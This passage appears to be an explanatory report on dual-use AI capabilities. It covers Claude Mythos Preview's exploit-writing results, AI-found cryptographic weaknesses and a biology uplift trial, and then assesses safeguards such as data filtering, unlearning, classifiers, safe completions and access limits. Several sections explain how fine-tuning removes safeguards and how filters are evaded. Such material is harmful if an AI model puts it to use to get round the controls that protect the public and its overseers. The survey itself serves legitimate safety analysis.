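The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. They wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this, and attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

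### What Mythos Preview could do

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that someone could use to make it misbehave, and an *exploit* is an input or piece of code designed to do that. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code on web pages, and Mozilla later fixed them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the unfixed version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 cases.

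In a broader test, each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. The team graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got further. Mythos Preview took full control of ten separate targets, all with every available fix installed. That is about one success in 700 attempts, but an attacker can make thousands of attempts and may need only one to work.

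The team also had the model search for unknown flaws, with little more instruction than a request to find a vulnerability in a given program. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An outsider could use the flaw to crash a machine over a network. That search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had tested heavily with automated tools, though the team thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. The model failed to write a working exploit for a third flaw, in software that separates customers who share a cloud computer.

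The model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, as Carlini and colleagues point out. But its training data presumably described many similar mistakes, so Rogers and Luccioni's objection still applies in part. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability.

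Outsiders could not check most of these findings in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Its security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

### Why finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw go together

Many vulnerabilities arise because a programmer assumed something that isn't always true. Suppose the programmer of a cinema's booking system assumed every order would be for at least one seat, but nothing in the code enforces this. To find the flaw, someone has to notice the assumption and see that an order could break it. To fix it, they have to know where such an order would enter the program and add a check that doesn't block ordinary customers. To exploit it, they have to work out what the program would do with such an order and whether they could profit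 from the result. All three tasks require a person or model to follow what the code does, which may differ from what its author intended.

A model that gets better at following code should get better at finding, fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting. But the skills did not develop at the same time. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Writing an exploit often takes a long series of steps that must all work, so a model can learn to fix a flaw before it learns to exploit it.

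Writing exploits also helps defenders. Maintainers waste time on suspected vulnerabilities that turn out to be harmless, whereas a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Epoch AI suggests that this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Removing the model's ability to write exploits would also make its bug reports less reliable.

### Tests outside Anthropic

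*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network.

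*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) described two harder tests from university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and leaves the usual defences on. ExploitGym uses 898 known vulnerabilities in widely used software, with some defences off and a two-hour limit. Anthropic ran its own models on both, and ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts.

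| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control (of 41) | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, successful exploits (of 898) | 15 | 157 |
| AISI's network attack, completed (of 10 attempts) | 0 | 3 |
| AISI's network attack, average steps (of 32) | 16 | 22 |

The last two rows come from the same attempts. Counting completed attacks makes it look as if a new ability appeared, but counting steps shows an improvement of about a third. Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same when they rescored arithmetic.

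Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) with exploits reported in 2026. The models had to steal the money in a simulation, and only Mythos Preview succeeded against all 12.

### A jump or the existing trend

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this strong would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

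Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to testers using different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy for the results to distinguish the models. The difference between versions may also affect AISI's results. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

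The index mostly measures how well models write exploits. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 organisations, including some that had access to the model, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier when someone has already narrowed the search.

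The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This result comes from a single program, and the earlier tools may have left little to find, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws.

Within about four months, another company's model had reached a level similar to Mythos Preview's. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), published in August, lists a score of 25% on ExploitGym in two hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 cases, also 25%, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one assigned, which left 157 successes, or 17%. The comparison therefore depends on whether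 GPT-5.6 Sol's score also excludes such cases.

### How unintended the skill was

Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is hard to call simply unintended. If Anthropic's account is right, nobody chose data or rewards to produce it. But Anthropic did want the improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that led to it, and the material used to teach a model programming is full of bugs and fixes. Anthropic's statement that it did not "explicitly" train the model for this skill also doesn't rule out coding exercises that closely resemble security work. Anthropic has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how close the resemblance was.

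The skill was not wholly unexpected either. Anthropic regularly ran its models on the open-source test, which would make little sense if it expected no progress. The size and speed of the improvement seem to have surprised the company, given what it had written about Opus 4.6 a month before. Forecasting methods might have narrowed the gap between its expectations and the results, but only for tests that already existed.

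Anthropic also welcomed the skill for defence but worried about its use in attacks, and first gave the model only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Apparently, the skill was partly foreseen but was not a goal of training.

Leaving hacking material out of a model's training data would make it easier to tell whether hacking skill comes from general training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. Beam's developers excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack guides from the training data, and also trained the model to refuse requests for such material. They still rated its ability to attack systems on its own as "competent but clearly bounded", and thought better supporting software would probably raise its scores.

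This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the translation experiments on PaLM, in which researchers trained models with and without the relevant text. The report does not compare Beam with a version trained on the excluded material, and filters of this kind can miss some of what they are meant to remove. Still, the result suggests that removing the most obvious sources is not enough to remove the skill.

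### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

Models have found software flaws, which are usually mistakes in one program that its maintainers can correct. In December 2026 it emerged that models had also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used security systems.

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the best-known methods, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. If someone finds a much faster way to reverse such a calculation, every program that relies on it becomes less secure, however well its code is written.

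In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

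On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had already issued a joint statement with two other US agencies on the companies' discoveries. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA told organisations that run national security systems to list where they use vulnerable methods and move faster to *post-quantum cryptography*. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. An executive order earlier in the year had brought the federal deadline for the change forward from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

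Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies also called for a faster change, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). One signatory was Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Its chief executive, who had received a private briefing, said organisations should assume that RSA and another common method, elliptic-curve cryptography, could be at risk.

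Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also haven't said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

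VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this research, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The NSA disputed reports of such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but did not say whether it had asked for a pause or a narrower programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

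Anthropic had separately published papers that weaken the mathematical case for two of the new post-quantum standards but do not offer a practical way to break them. The companies say the secret findings are unrelated and do not affect the new standards. Still, the papers suggest that the replacement methods could also turn out to have weaknesses, and Otto's report stresses the value of systems that let their owners easily replace the encryption.

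The agencies connected the discoveries to the models' growing ability to solve hard mathematical problems. If that is the source, cryptographic skill is even harder to separate from its harmless uses than skill with code. Mathematicians want models that can find faster methods of calculation, and cryptographers routinely attack one another's systems because people trust systems that have withstood attacks. But the companies have not described how they trained the unreleased models, and they were deliberately testing the models' cryptographic abilities, so it is impossible to say how much of this skill arose without training aimed at it.

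### Biology and the limits of written knowledge

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) noted in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that by 2025 the best models also outperformed experts on biology tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. These tests covered planning experiments, working out why they had failed and knowing the relevant facts. The scores raised the fear that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus.

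Hong and colleagues tested how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that mimic how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants used a virus common in gene therapy. A random half could use the internet but no language models, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team had the models' safety filters switched off, so those filters can't explain the result.

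| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The two groups differed by only one person in how many completed the core tasks. Neither result in the table was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Participants with models had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it.

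The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that might matter if many people tried.

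Participants' experience suggests why the models' high test scores did not translate into more help. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because keeping cells sterile is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not recognise the mistake. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

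The hacking and biology results also differ because the experiments measured different things. Mythos Preview worked alone and could test its ideas immediately by running a program. In the biology trial, a person had to understand the advice, carry it out by hand and wait for living cells to grow. The nearest equivalent in security is Anthropic's report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But that report is an anecdote with no comparison group, and the engineers already worked with software.

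Hong and colleagues' result applies to models from mid-2025. They warn against using it to estimate the worst that a leading model could enable, particularly one connected to specialised biology tools or automated equipment. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder.

### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

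In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely dangerous knowledge tracks general ability. If such knowledge depended on specialised training, developers could leave that training out and lose little else. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests, including MMLU and the GSM8K maths problems, into one general score for each model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. The general score captured about 71% of the variation across the tests.

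They then compared it with scores on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The figures here are rank correlations, where 100% would mean that the two measures put the models in exactly the same order:

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
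| Computer security | 86.0% | 85.7% |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safe. The hazardous subjects correlated with the general score at least as strongly as GPQA, an ordinary test of graduate-level science, which had a correlation of 77.7%.

These models dated from 2024 and earlier and ranged from very small to fairly large, and such a wide range tends to produce high correlations. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in newer work. It tested 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, on hazardous chemistry and biology, and knowledge rose over time within every family. It also used multiple-choice questions, which test what a model can recognise and may overstate what it could explain unprompted.

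*One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one general factor explained 79.4% of the variation in scores across tests of leading models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in computer security, where a single factor explained 95.25% of the variation across 23 tasks. Security skill may be nearly all one ability, or the tasks may be too similar to tell different skills apart.

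Even when general scores correlate strongly with security skill, a specific ability can appear suddenly. Opus 4.6 could find and fix vulnerabilities well but almost never exploited them, while its successor could do all three. Anthropic might have predicted from general scores that its next model would be better at security, but not that it would start writing working exploits.

General and hazardous knowledge may still be separable, because the correlation comes from models whose developers mostly let both rise together. The weapons-knowledge test that Ren and colleagues used also measures whether developers can remove such knowledge from a trained model. If they succeeded, the model would have a high general score and a low score for hazardous knowledge.

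## Why technical safeguards struggle to hold a model to its intended uses

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can prevent only the harms that depend on that knowledge, and many harms do not. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The email's text is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

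Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model could help with disinformation without writing anything false. Someone could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and then add the misleading context separately. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts on social media did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. In biology, they argue that most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping.

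Some researchers conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email scanners, lists of malicious web addresses and the software that social networks use to find fake accounts. A company that runs a closed model can also review all of an account's requests and learn more than it could from a single one.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user wants them for, so a model should always refuse to make them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. To block those images, a developer has to block all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this is worthwhile, because refusing to draw nudes limits users much less than refusing to write emails.

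A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their general rule. It argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to decide case by case. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on developers, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". They disagree partly because Amodei is thinking of rare and specialised tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking mostly of everyday ones.

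The context argument is also weaker for a model that carries out a whole task. A model that writes one email has little information about the plan, but one that breaks into a network step by step has most of the attack in its context. That context may still not show whether the network's owner has hired the user to test it. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could cite an analysis that found little added risk from open models in automated searches for software flaws. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits two years later, so the risk needs reassessing.

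### Filtering the training data

The claim that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering assumes that nobody can separate the dangerous part of biology from the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with and without text on hazardous biology. They measured the results with the biology part of the weapons-knowledge test that Ren and colleagues used. Its questions are close to the subject of bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

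The filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist texts. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the other 8% and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded the entire 8%. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

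Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, which has four options per question, so a model could score well without knowing the subject. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, and the models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. However, the strictest filter removed one document in 12, and they acknowledge that this may have effects that standard tests miss.

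Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. "Deep Ignorance" tested whether further training would also restore hazardous biology knowledge to models whose pretraining data had been filtered to exclude it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Even harmless training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

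That is a large improvement, but the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply train for longer. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The weapons-knowledge test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might take more expertise.

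Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although a person could often find them too. *Circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences held when someone both trained the model further and gave it an abstract.

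The researchers also tried teaching models false information about hazardous biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Such a filter would struggle to remove GPT-2's accidental French, which came partly from short phrases inside English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of this size are too weak for tests of dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

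They trained a classifier to label each token using the text on both sides of it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. They then filtered the medical tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads these tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. In *removal*, they also replaced the tokens with a marker, so the model never saw them.

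Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as a loss of training compute. They measured how well a filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest models, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth as much compute to match one trained with document filtering, and a seven-thousandth as much to match one trained with token removal. A model trained with token removal and 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore be about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP.

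The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one model wrote that they "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but scores in subjects far from medicine did not fall noticeably. A developer that filtered out hazardous virology should therefore expect the model to lose some knowledge of ordinary virology.

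Removing tokens from the training data also made it easier to teach models to refuse. After being trained to decline medical questions, these models refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered general questions. A model trained on filtered documents refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. But the models trained on filtered data were worse at telling branches of medicine apart, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer probably could not use this method to permit one branch and forbid another.

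Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but this may not hold for every ability. In experiments on PaLM, removing translations from the training data hurt translation much less in the larger model than in the smaller one. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very large models might similarly learn from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses.

### Which abilities a filter can remove

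O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic writing sometimes made models easier to misuse, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abusive text to recognise and refuse it.

By this reasoning, filtering can do little about most everyday misuse. To prevent a model from imitating a bank's tone, a developer would have to remove most formal correspondence from its training data, and a model trained without summaries could still read and write. Hacking is somewhere in between. Beam could still attack systems after its developers filtered out hacking material, probably because ordinary programming teaches much of the same skill.

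A filter also can't remove a discovery that nobody has written down. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 came from mathematical research with unreleased models. Even if a developer deleted everything known about attacks on encryption from the training data, which would make the model much less useful to honest cryptographers, a model good enough at mathematics might still find a new attack.

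### Unlearning and self-destructing models

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for methods of *unlearning*, or removing knowledge from a finished model. One leading method, RMU, trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal signals, while other text produces much the same signals as before. The model then performs badly on the subject, but much of the knowledge seems to remain in its parameters.

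Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering by training each of their largest models on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. These are the amounts of text required, relative to RMU:

| Safeguard | Text needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens by loss masking | 3 |
| Removing tokens | 13 |

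RMU also lost its effect faster than filtering as models grew. Right after unlearning, the RMU model was considerably worse at medical text than the filtered models, so a test then would have made it look safest. Developers therefore need to test how easily an ability returns as well as whether the model currently shows it.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson et al., 2022) proposes training a model so that it remains useful for its original purpose but is hard to adapt to a particular harmful task. Developers simulate an attacker who trains the model on that task, then adjust the model's parameters so that such attempts make little progress. Simpler methods of hiding unwanted information did not make adaptation much harder for an attacker.

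Henderson and colleagues aimed to increase the computing power, data and skill that an attacker needs, and did not expect to make misuse impossible. They had to name the harmful task in advance. This is a problem for general-purpose models because users keep finding new tasks for them. Training against simulated attackers has also been hard to scale. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to test TAR, a later method of this kind, because it was expensive and earlier studies had found that it damaged models' writing and that its protection often failed under further training.

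### Sorting good requests from bad ones

If a model keeps a dual-use ability, its developer can try to stop harmful requests as they arrive. Many companies run a *classifier*, a program that estimates whether a request or an answer breaks the rules. Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a service receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

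| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests, or 8.7%, are malicious. Catching every malicious request would raise that share only to 9.1%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group of honest users. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share to 49%.

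With the original filter, the service refuses between ten and eleven legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. Whether that is worth doing depends on how serious the harm is. Most people would accept frustrating ten students to stop one person from making a dangerous virus, but not refusing ten business letters to stop one rude one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same tradeoff for intimate images and emails.

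Filters can do better when they are applied only to a narrow subject. If 10,000 of the million requests concern dangerous pathogens and 100 of those are malicious, a filter with the same error rates would flag 95 malicious requests and 99 legitimate ones. In practice, the false alarm rate would probably be higher, because legitimate questions about pathogens resemble malicious ones more closely than ordinary requests do. But the service could leave the other 990,000 requests unfiltered.

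Looking at whole accounts also reduces chance errors. If an ordinary user sends 20 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alarms is about one in a thousand. Someone who sends 20 malicious requests would almost certainly set off at least three. However, false alarms are not independent. A professional who tests companies' security will trigger the filter repeatedly for the same legitimate reason, so an account's history can't always show whether its owner is honest.

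Determined users can also get around filters and refusals, often cheaply.

### Safe completions

For years, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to judge the user's intent and then either help fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why this works badly when the intent is unclear. In biology and computer security, a general answer may be safe while a detailed one could help an attacker, but a model trained this way can only comply or refuse, based on a guess about the user's intent.

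OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a Fourth of July celebration, doing a school project or building a bomb. With *safe completions*, which OpenAI introduced in GPT-5, it trains the model by judging the answer itself, which should be as helpful as possible without breaking the safety rules. The model might explain how to set off fireworks safely but leave out details that would help someone build an explosive.

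In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model that the company had trained to refuse, especially on dual-use requests. GPT-5's remaining failures were less serious, and it was much more helpful overall. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in internal experiments designed to isolate the effect of the training method.

Safe completions avoid part of the context problem because they don't depend on who is asking. They work best when a less detailed answer is still useful, as it often is in chemistry or biology, though a specialist who needs the missing details still has to get them elsewhere. But a polite email about a deadline has no safer version, because a fraudster and an office worker want the same text. Similarly, an exploit has to work to prove that a flaw is real.

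### Limiting who can use a model

Developers can also restrict access to a model instead of changing what it does. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By August, two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to help fraudsters much.

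Anthropic had a clearer use for the delay with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Since the same skills help both attackers and defenders, restricting them to defenders for a while can be more useful than removing them. But a small software project outside the programme could not use the model to search its own code, and it would face the same attackers later.

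Programmes for vetted users extend this idea. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, gives people who verify their identity more help with security work. Rathi and Radford propose offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. A developer could make the full model by teaching the filtered one the missing material, rather than training another from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users, so that a filtered model's ability to use supplied information becomes an advantage.

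Vetting users provides some of the context a model lacks, such as whether a user works for a hospital or a security company. But it can't show what an approved person will do with the answer, and criminals can steal an approved account. It also tends to favour people with an employer who can vouch for them over students and independent researchers.

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It is separately delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the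 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the training delay.

The release pause shows that a developer can make release conditional on its safeguards, which xAI did not do when it launched Grok's photo editing. It also shows that Anthropic thought its filters had not kept up with its models. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that a company has little reason to look hard for misuse it cannot prevent, so they wanted outsiders to test for such misuse. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have.

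### How soon open models catch up

Restricting access to a model works only until someone else offers a similar one. The protection is weakest when that other model has open weights, because users can run it on their own computers without the developer's filters or monitoring. Only safeguards inside the parameters remain, and users can try to train those away. The most durable of these safeguards comes from filtering the training data, but every developer of a capable open model would have to do it, because a single unfiltered release would make the unwanted ability available.

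O'Brien and colleagues, relying on studies from 2024, estimate that open models are six to twelve months behind closed ones. Some abilities take longer to become available. After Meta withheld Voicebox, sixteen months passed before other researchers published a model trained on the same task.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models still lag by six to twelve months, they would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. They might take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in computer security.

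A browser flaw can be fixed within a few months if the developers know about it and users install the update. Replacing the encryption in banks, government offices and old equipment takes years, and the US federal deadline for doing so is 2030. Even if open models took two years to match the skill of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, they could rediscover the weaknesses in today's encryption while many systems still depended on it.

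## Laws, licences and usage policies based on intended purpose

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended purpose. A firm that sells ladders states their purpose, tests them for that purpose and for predictable mistakes, and is generally not responsible if a burglar uses one to reach a window. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the same idea to software.

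The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the EU AI Act's definition of intended purpose, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Authorities look for the purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the stated purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

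The purpose matters because the Act attaches many of its heaviest duties to *high-risk* uses, such as hiring, education and access to essential services. A program sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if it runs on the same model as a program sold for ranking recipes, which is not high-risk.

A general chatbot can do many different tasks, so the concept of intended purpose fits it badly, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI’s intended purpose could define companies’ EU regulatory burden* points out. A stated purpose of "general assistance" excludes almost nothing, and if the provider lists a few tasks instead, customers will soon find others. The provider may not know about some of the system's abilities, as OpenAI did not know that DALL·E could turn a photograph of a cat into a sketch.

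### How the AI Act treats general-purpose models

The Act avoids part of this problem by setting separate rules for models. It defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer sells it. Under the Commission's rough test, as described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would have qualified.

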